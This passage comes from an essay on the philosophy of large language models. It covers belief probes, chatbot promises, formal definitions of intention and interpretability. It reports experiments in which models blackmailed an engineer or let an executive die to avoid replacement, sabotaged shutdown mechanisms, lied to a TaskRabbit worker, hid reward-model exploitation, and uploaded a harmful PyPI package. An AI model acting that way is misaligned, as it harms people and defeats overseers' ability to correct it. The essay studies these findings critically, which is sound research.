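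In another experiment, two models reasoned about each case several times and gave a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So if these models have beliefs, some of those beliefs belong to a running copy and not to the weights. Chalmers also thinks that we talk to something tied to the memory of one conversation.

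These results make it reasonable to say that a model "thinks" a patient is probably ill, at least as a way of predicting its decisions. But they do not refute Searle, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Pretending that chatbots mean things

Mallory accepts that a chatbot's output has no literal meaning but denies that its users must be confused. Mallory proposes that the text is a prop in a game of make-believe where the chatbot is a character who can talk. When children play that the floor is lava, the carpet is also a prop, and its real edges determine who gets burned in the game.

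People can learn facts from such a game. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where a real town is by imagining Italy as a boot. Similarly, a passenger who imagines that the assistant is telling them when the flight leaves can learn the departure time if the system is reliable.

This account is plausible for someone who asks a phone for the capital of Burkina Faso. It is less plausible for a customer who can't tell whether an airline's chat window connects to software or to an employee, because that customer isn't pretending anything. Mallory doesn't claim that everyone is pretending, and grants that some people are deluded about chatbots.

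### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Successful predictions do not establish what happens inside the network, so some researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They record the activations for many true and false statements and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. They can then use the probe on statements it has not seen.

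Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used probes to study models playing characters with outdated beliefs. The characters were ten historical people and five general types from past eras. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have accepted (for Darwin, that the luminiferous aether transmits light) and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They adjusted the probe's scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

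Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character 98 per cent of the time. But the probe's scores for statements the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. When Sturgeon and colleagues had the model state one of these beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," it stood by the claim 14 per cent of the time.

Other kinds of training had larger effects. Sturgeon and colleagues tested a version of the model with "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. Probe scores for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56 per cent of the time. A more thorough method of character training raised scores by only 0.12, yet the model defended the character's false beliefs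 62 per cent of the time. How often a model defends a claim is therefore a poor guide to the change in its probe score.

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether the model believes it. Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions help to identify what else a belief-like state would need:

- **Accuracy:** the state should usually match the facts on subjects where the model is well informed.
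- **Coherence:** if the state marks "refunds are available after travel" as true, it should mark the denial of this as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state should mark truth across different subjects, such as fares and chemistry.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state when it produces its output.

There is some evidence for each, but coherence can fail badly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented documents to implant false facts, including that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If a student did this, a teacher would be unsure what the student believed. The model was generally much more consistent when questioned about more plausible falsehoods, such as that cakes bake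 best at 450°F.

Training can also make a test of belief less informative. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a small model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as fact. On simple questions about new false statements, the share of answers that followed the statement without mentioning the prompt rose from 9 to 86 per cent. They then rewarded the model for answering this way, and concluded that its high scores had become harder to trust. The model's activations showed little sign that it registered the statements as false, which is better evidence of belief than its answers alone. But a model that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions could still lack original intentionality in Searle's sense, and no probe is designed to detect it.

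### A promise of a discount

Beliefs matter for responsibility partly because deceiving people means knowingly misleading them. If an assistant misstates a refund policy and nothing inside it represents the correct one, the error may come from an outdated page in its prompt. If the assistant does represent the correct policy, an investigator should ask whether training rewarded answers that please customers.

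Promises raise a different problem, because they create obligations. Someone who promises to mow your lawn owes this to you in particular. Statements create milder obligations of the same kind. A person who tells you that the bank is open on Sunday owes you an apology or an excuse if it is closed. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we have to describe what chatbots do as stating and promising, yet nobody may have the resulting obligations. The chatbot seems unable to owe anyone anything, and nobody at the company chose or foresaw the sentence. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

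Several philosophers reply that the chatbot speaks for the company or its engineers. Löhr agrees in simple cases. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. He then imagines a future Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home, promises to buy a product as soon as it comes out, and fails to. The technicians find no defect, and Amazon had warned that the device would make mistakes while it learned. Löhr concludes that the promise was not Amazon's, so we must either extend the notion of responsibility to the chatbot or accept that it doesn't really speak.

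Suppose an airline's assistant apologises to a passenger for a delay and adds, "I promise you 20 per cent off your next booking." The passenger books another flight, and the airline refuses the discount because it has no such policy. As in Löhr's example, nobody decided to make this promise. But only the airline can reduce its fares, and it provided the assistant to deal with customers, so the passenger knows whom to hold to the promise. Derived meaning is enough, because the passenger only has to understand what the airline appears to be offering. The airline also had more control than Amazon did in Löhr's example. The airline's customers do not normally change the model's weights by talking to the assistant, and the airline could have had a filter send any offer of money to an employee first.

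The answer changes if the passenger spends an hour coaxing the chatbot into promising free flights for life. The words are just as clear, but the passenger has no reason to think the airline is offering this. The answer depends on what the passenger could reasonably believe about the airline, not on any belief or commitment of the chatbot's.

Löhr's gap is more convincing when the promise concerns the chatbot's own conduct. In one of his examples, an assistant gets a film's starting time wrong and promises to be more careful in future. The company can't be careful on the assistant's behalf, and the assistant may retain nothing of the conversation, so it seems best to say that nobody has promised anything. Löhr thinks this would leave us without words for what happened, but on Mallory's account we can say that the assistant made a promise only in the make-believe. The airline can't use the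 same description to refuse the discount, because the passenger paid real money for the ticket.

### Why people attribute meaning to chatbots

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Mallory disputes this conclusion because the secretary could have been absorbed in a game of make-believe while knowing that ELIZA was a program, and her request for privacy fits either explanation.

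De Santis and Rizzi (2025), in *Noosemia*, argue that LLMs have a stronger effect of this kind because their replies are fluent and often surprisingly apt, and users can't reconstruct how the system arrived at them. They compare these users to a magician's audience, who know there is a trick but are astonished anyway. Their evidence is largely anecdotal, including their own first encounters with chatbots and a story told by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about being stunned by an answer from GPT-5. They say they have not tried to measure the effect. It is also unclear how much the effect depends on not knowing how the system works, since ELIZA affected people with much simpler replies, and the secretary was affected even with its programmer close at hand.

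Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. It recommends repeatedly stepping back to recall how the systems actually work. This is good advice for a customer who is about to rely on a chatbot's promise, but it is less useful to an employee who has to predict what the assistant will do next. The intentional stance still works better for that purpose.

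## Intention: whether a model does things on purpose

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this story to distinguish an intended result from a foreseen side effect. Bob intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, though he is to blame for destroying it. If the wind had also carried a spark to a barn a mile away, that would have been an accident, because Bob neither wanted nor foresaw it.

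An intention here is the purpose for which someone acts. If an airline's LLM agent cancels a passenger's ticket, it may have done so by accident, because it confused two people with the same name. It may have cancelled the ticket as a means of freeing a seat for someone else. Or it may have been merging duplicate customer records and predicted that the passenger would lose the ticket as a side effect. The passenger is stranded in every case, but the airline has a different problem to fix in each. The most worrying is an agent that takes people's seats when it needs them.

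### A formal definition

Ward and colleagues build on the idea that someone intended a result if they would have had no reason to act had it been guaranteed by other means. Suppose Bob burns down a garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

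Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, had already given this idea a mathematical form. They describe an agent by the probabilities it assigns to different ways the world might be, and by its utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each complete outcome. The agent does *a* in order to affect a set of results *O* if

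EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU(*a*′, with *O* fixed as under *a*) for any *a*′ in REF(*a*),

and if this stops being true for any smaller set taken from *O*. EU is expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the agent's probabilities. REF(*a*) is the reference set, which contains the alternatives we compare with *a*. The right-hand side is what the best alternative would be worth if the results in *O* came out just as they would have done under *a*.

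Suppose Bob wants the insurance money only to pay off a debt. He values paying it at 100, losing the garage at −30, and feeling guilty about Alice's car at −10. Lighting the fire is therefore worth 60 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| What is guaranteed to happen anyway | Value of doing nothing | At least 60? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The insurer pays | 100 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | −10 | No |

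Bob intended the payment, even though it is only a means, because if he were sure to get it anyway, he would be better off without the fire. He did not intend to destroy the car.

The condition about smaller sets deals with people who act for several reasons at once. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50, but the bomb would still be worth 100, so Louis would plant it. The same is true of Sibella. If we considered one death at a time, we would conclude that he intended neither. He would lose his reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intended both. This reasoning doesn't make the damage to Alice's car intended, because guaranteeing the insurance payment alone removes Bob's reason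 for the fire.

A further clause defines the intended result as the one with the highest utility among those the agent considers possible. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives. But the surgeon does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it, because survival has the higher utility for the surgeon.

Ward and colleagues found a flaw in this clause. An algorithm that recommends videos might get the most utility when a user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. By the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep, because that is the best possible result, and does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause. Ward and colleagues' version fixes a result only in circumstances where the agent was trying to bring it about. They prove that, under this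 version, an agent intends only results that its decision causes according to its own picture of the world.

Both definitions leave a good deal to the judgment of whoever applies them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the collision and the man's death count as separate events, the person who diverts the trolley intended the collision but not the death. If they count as one event, that person intended to kill him. The result also depends on which alternatives are considered. Someone who takes a job that pays well and impresses his girlfriend does so for both reasons if the alternative was unemployment, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job with the same pay. The mathematics clarifies what people disagree about but does not resolve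 the disagreement.

### Testing a model's purposes

Nobody can look up an LLM's utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs only behaviour. Write Γ(*M*) for what a system does in situation *M*. The system intended a result *O* if

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *O* guaranteed),

again with nothing superfluous in *O*. They prove that this agrees with the definition based on utilities if the system chooses the best action in every altered situation and changes course only when it gains by doing so.

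The test can show that a natural assumption about a system's goal is wrong. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, and the agent learned to run there. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin had therefore not been its purpose, although it had behaved during training just as an agent that wanted coins would. A version trained with coins in many places did change course.

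Ward and colleagues tried the same thing on GPT-4, giving it the goal of making the user say "banana". When asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but kept hinting at the yellow fruit if the user suggested an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first, which the definition counts as an intended means.

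One of Ward and colleagues' examples went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or may have shifted the balance from being helpful towards avoiding harm.

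This is a general problem with LLMs because the usual way to guarantee a result for them is to write it in the prompt, and any sentence in the prompt can change the output for other reasons. An experimenter can put a coin in front of a game-playing agent without telling it anything else. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that changing the context easily alters a model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. One answer is to vary many details and see which ones affect the output.

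The test is also easy to pass. If we compare only outputs, as in the banana game, even a thermostat seems to intend to warm the room, since it switches off when the sun has already warmed it. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

### The blackmail experiments

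The best-known test of whether LLMs do harm on purpose comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails, which showed that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an extramarital affair. They encouraged the model to think about the long-term consequences of its actions and left it two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. In most runs it threatened to expose the affair.

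Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most of them did so when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived" and acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real deployment would usually offer other options.

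The models' reasoning reads like a plan. In a sample that Anthropic later published, the model has the goal of serving American interests, and an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down. It reasons that the shutdown would end its ability to pursue this goal and that its best response is to use Kyle's affair against him. It notes that this "could be considered blackmail" and goes ahead. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path". Under the definition, the threat was a means of stopping the shutdown, and stopping the shutdown was a means of continuing to serve American interests. Kyle's distress would be closer to a side effect. Exposing the affair was not the aim, since the threat works only while the affair is secret.

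A model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what produced its output, so changes in its behaviour across versions of the experiment are better evidence. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it believed the situation was real than when it suspected a test. We would expect this if the model was trying to avoid replacement, because blackmailing an imaginary person would not help it do so. But we would also expect it if training had taught the model to behave well whenever a prompt looked like a safety test. PYMNTS reports in *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* that explicit instructions not to jeopardise human safety reduced the misbehaviour but did not end it.

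The definition suggests a more direct variation, which is to add an email showing that the chief executive has already cancelled the replacement. A model that threatened Kyle in order to survive should then leave him alone. But a model that was merely continuing a thriller should also leave him alone, because a character whose job is safe has no motive for blackmail. Since both explanations predict the same change, this result would show that the blackmail had a purpose within the story, but not that the model had any purpose beyond it.

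### Where the blackmail came from

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) considered three explanations for the models' behaviour. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, it might have spread from other parts of training, or safety training might not have covered such situations. They concluded that the lack of coverage was largely responsible. Almost all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. When given a company's emails and the ability to send its own, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would be expected to.

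In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name should not affect a system with a settled aim of its own, but it would affect a model that is working out how a particular character would behave, since safety training had attached good behaviour to the character called Claude. The model still misbehaved at a high rate under the name Claude, so even that character was not reliably good.

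Attempts to fix the problem support the same conclusion. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down opportunities to misbehave that were very similar to those in the tests, but this only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement, even though the assistant in them was never at risk of being shut down. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

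The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's evaluation. The zeros for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are less informative, because Anthropic trained both models on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a zero on their current tests does not guarantee safety in other situations. In later simulations with models from six developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic looked for less dramatic problems, such as a model protecting another model or steering a human colleague. It separated these from "harmful compliance", in which a model does something harmful that a user requested. This distinction is useful because in harmful compliance the purpose plainly comes from the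 user.

Behavior learned from fiction can still be purposeful. Someone who learned from novels how blackmailers operate, and then blackmailed a colleague to keep a job, would have done it on purpose. But that person would still want the job if they went by a different name. For the models, the evidence fits a purpose that belongs to the character (the third candidate for agency discussed earlier) better than one that persists in the weights from one prompt to the next.

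### What chimpanzees have to do with it

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that researchers have been too quick to find purposes in such experiments. They criticise research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, and compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. But when Terrace went through hours of video, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

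Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. The researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model could not. In another study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so, which could simply mean that models follow instructions.

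They make the same complaint about the blackmail experiment. The scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so it shows that a model can produce blackmail but gives little evidence of how often one would do so in a less contrived situation. They suggest repeating such studies with an innocuous cover story. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert may waver when it learns that another is better, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. This comparison works well for experiments in which a model receives conflicting instructions about shutting down. It fits the blackmail experiment less well, because the models there combined two separate facts from the emails into a threat that nobody had asked for, rather than wavering between two instructions.

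A later reinterpretation of one shutdown experiment supports the call for controls. Some models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even after researchers told them to allow it, which looked like self-preservation. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda that traced much of this to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. It also proposes matching claims to evidence. Counting how often a model writes a threat supports a claim about behaviour, while showing that the threat misleads or harms people supports a claim about its effects. To claim that the model had an intention, researchers have to change possible causes one at a time and rule out rival explanations, including role-play.

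Their experiments show how easily a measurement can pick up something other than what it is meant to detect. They tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception from a model's activations on harmless cases, such as sarcasm, a game of giving wrong answers, and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line. The probes often classified these cases as deceptive.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) defends the research. It accepts that many experiments are unrealistic and lack hypotheses, but maintains that they still point to concerning behaviour. Gupta and colleagues discuss another defence, the precautionary argument that demands for more evidence delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. They agree that weak evidence can justify monitoring and reporting, but not describing an uncertain finding as settled. This seems right, since a deployer does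 not need to know whether an agent really wants to survive before deciding that someone should check its emails.

The argument about role-play is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor, whose behaviour offstage can't be predicted from their willingness to play a gangster. But an actor knows when they are acting, and a model may not. Anthropic has described an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to get a harmful package onto PyPI, the website where programmers get most of their Python software. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly stated that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. If models can mistake real situations for simulated ones, their behaviour in role-play is better evidence of how they will behave in reality than an actor's would be.

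This incident also shows why it is not enough to ask about purpose. The model uploaded the package as a means of completing its task, so by the formal definition it intended the upload. If it acted on its stated belief, it did not intend to endanger real people, much as Anscombe's man at the pump did not intend to poison anyone if he did not know about the poison. Anthropic describes the failure as a mixture of disregarding evidence and recklessness, which a test for malicious purposes alone would not have detected.

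### Whether a purpose is enough for blame

We can learn more about a system's purposes from its behaviour than sceptics sometimes allow. If a system keeps finding new routes to a result, stops when someone else provides the result, and ignores changes that make no difference to it, then calling the result its purpose explains what it does and helps to predict what it will do next. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* goes further and, much like Dennett, treats intentional states as grounded in behaviour. The blackmail experiments only partly met this behavioural standard. The models connected the threat to a goal in their reasoning, but the AI's name affected the results, which suggests that the goal depended on which character the prompt had led the model to play.

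Some evidence suggests that models have internal states that function partly like intentions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers replaced a model's answer with a random word, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The models typically said they had not. They might work this out by recomputing what they would have said, or they might consult an earlier internal prediction of their own output, which the paper calls an "intention". Even in the second case, the intention would cover only the next few words, far less than a plan to avoid being replaced would.

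Even if a future experiment proved that a model had threatened someone on purpose in this functional sense, that would not be enough to blame it. A chess program that gives up a knight to trap the queen also acts on purpose in this sense, because it would leave the knight where it is if the queen were already trapped, but nobody thinks the program could deserve blame for anything. To deserve blame, an agent must also be able to understand why it should not do something and hold back for that reason. The retrained Claude models come closer to this than a chess program does. After the training in giving advice, one of them considered blackmailing Kyle, described it as manipulative and a violation of his privacy, and decided to comply with the shutdown. But, as with the blackmail, a model could produce this reasoning by continuing a story, in this case about a more admirable character.

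Blame does not require intention either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the degree of blameworthiness by how much more likely the act made the bad outcome than an alternative would have, and they reduce the blame if the alternative had drawbacks of its own. They also argue that we should sometimes use the probabilities a person ought to have had, which covers cases like the driver who neglected the brakes.

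Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, looks for the relevant intentions in people instead. On this view, an AI system's output combines the intentions of everyone who chose its training objective, selected its data, deployed it or wrote its prompts, and the system adds none of its own. Hilbert is right that people made deliberate choices at each of these stages. But the definition gives an awkward result for these people. It implies that Anthropic did not intend the blackmail, because Anthropic would have had no less reason to train Claude if someone else had been certain to blackmail Kyle anyway. Hilbert concedes that hardly anyone intends the harmful output, and therefore grades responsibility partly by what people could have foreseen.

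Foresight is also a better basis than intention for blaming a deployer. Bob did not mean to destroy Alice's car, but that would be a poor defence. Since 2025, companies have had published evidence of what an agent might do if they give it access to private emails and let it send messages without review.

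## Opacity: what can and cannot be seen inside a model

A system is opaque to someone who cannot know the facts that explain its output. Neither Moffatt nor the tribunal found out why Air Canada's chatbot had misstated the refund policy. LLMs raise several problems of opacity, and some are much easier to solve than others. People often call LLMs black boxes that even their developers can't see into, which is partly true but treats these problems as one.

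### Secrecy, expertise and scale

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret. The people affected by the system may lack the training to understand it. A system that learns from data may also work in a way that does not match human reasoning, on a scale that nobody can follow. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* concludes that the remedy should depend on the source.

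The airline assistant described earlier told one customer in eleven to claim the reduced fare after travelling. Customers can't see its system prompt, because the airline keeps it private. If the airline handed over the prompt and the probability of every token, most customers would not know what to do with them, but they could hire an expert who did. The expert could rerun the conversation and confirm that "after" had a probability of 9 per cent, but could not find out why by reading the model's billions of weights.

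A court can overcome secrecy by ordering a company to disclose its prompts, code and weights, and it can appoint an expert, but it can't make the developer hand over an explanation the developer doesn't have. A common rule of thumb is that a model does about two arithmetical operations per weight for each token it produces, so a model with 100 billion weights does about 200 billion operations per token. Someone who checked one operation every second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years to check a single token.

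Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the steps that matter for knowing or justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements. So an LLM can be less opaque to its developer than to a customer, and less opaque to the developer this year than last year.

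*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice, because of their size, and in principle, because they form their own models of the patterns in the data. That seems right for anyone who wants to know everything about how the system works. But Humphreys's definition of opacity covers only the relevant elements, and which elements are relevant depends on the question. If the assistant gave the wrong answer because someone had pasted last year's policy into its prompt, the customer can understand what went wrong without knowing anything about the weights.

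### The procedure, the code and the run

The philosopher Kathleen Creel sets secrecy and lack of expertise aside and looks at what remains opaque to skilled people with full access. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things they may want to know:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs.
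- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the data and the hardware.

A system can have any one of these without the others. Cosmic rays, for example, can flip bits in a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt its data. Scientists who understood the software perfectly would still miss the error unless they examined that particular run.

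We know the algorithm that trained an LLM but not the one it learned. The code that runs the network is fairly short, and engineers understand it, since it mostly multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order. With the weights and the input, they can trace the response of every neuron (a small unit that computes one number). But Creel points out that someone who traced a neural network in this way still would not know why it succeeded or how much each neuron contributed.

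The run is the easiest of the three to make transparent. The deployer can record which version of the model answered, the temperature setting, the full text the model received and the tokens it produced. These records often settle the practical question, for example by showing that the assistant never received the current policy.

| What someone might want to see | User | Deployer | Developer | Court |
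|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input and settings for one reply | Only their own messages | Yes, if it keeps records | Sometimes | Yes, if anyone kept records |
| Code and weights | Only if published | Only if published or supplied | Yes | Yes, by order |
| Procedure the network learned | No | No | In fragments | Only what experts can find |

Investigators may be too late to examine the run in the first row. If the airline deletes its records after a day, the run becomes permanently opaque, and a court order cannot recover them. This opacity results from the deletion rather than from the complexity of LLMs.

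### Tracing an answer through the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure that a network has learned. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then selling. They did not study its neurons directly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Their method works around this as follows:

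1. They train a second network to imitate the output of the model's neurons using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. They label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly.
3. They run a prompt and record wherever the imitation differs from the original. These differences go into the analysis as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.
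4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token.
5. They discard the weak connections and group similar features together. The result is a diagram of a circuit, which they call an attribution graph.
6. They change the features inside the original model and check whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the formula for the contribution of a feature *s* to a later feature or token *t*:

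*A<sub>s→t</sub>* = *a<sub>s</sub>* × *w<sub>s→t</sub>*,

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is how active *s* is, and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is the strength of its influence on *t* for this prompt. If the Texas feature has an activation of 3 and an influence of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 1.5. A feature with an activation of zero contributes nothing and does not appear in the diagram.

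Lindsey and colleagues' simplest example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first have worked out that Dallas is in Texas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

The interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". But the diagram also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised shortcut contributed to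 the answer alongside the two-step reasoning.

The method can also detect something that a model has learned to hide. Anthropic had trained another model to exploit known flaws in reward models and penalised it for mentioning them. One flaw was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing these flaws that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one when they removed the dialogue format. When they suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability that the model would start the extra verse fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. The researchers already knew about the hidden goal, which made it much easier to find.

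### How much the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they warn that even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* adds that it takes a person a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. An airline assistant's prompt may be far longer, with thousands of words of policy.

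*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) lists three gaps in the method, each of which would matter in an investigation. First, the method does not model attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another, and its diagrams take the attention patterns as given. If an assistant had both an old and a new refund policy in its prompt and followed the old one, the method could not show why it had attended to that one. Second, the error nodes may contain the part of the computation that matters. Third, the method has difficulty representing circuits that stayed inactive, which could make it hard to explain why a safeguard did not work.

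Several groups made this kind of tracing easier in 2026. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling, which had taken much of the human effort. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) introduces a method for tracing circuits through the model's own neurons with fewer resources. Independent auditors could use this method.

Neurons also turned out to be less confusing than they had seemed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to questions about password-cracking software and to questions about the Gospels. The connection is that it promotes the word "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron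 added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the company Goodfire, reached a similar conclusion in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which describes neurons as predictable units whose work can be summarised concisely.

Their colleague Nick Cammarata is even more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he reports that most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights can now be understood, and he blames much of the earlier confusion on poor tools and design faults in early networks. He calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, Lindsey and colleagues could explain only a quarter of prompts more because their method was early than because of a permanent limit.

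Even someone who knows what most neurons do may not know why a model gave a particular answer. Humphreys cites the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a record of every molecule in a glass of water would be a mountain of computer tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. Similarly, a complete list of neurons could give an investigator structural transparency without functional transparency.

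### Turning activations into sentences

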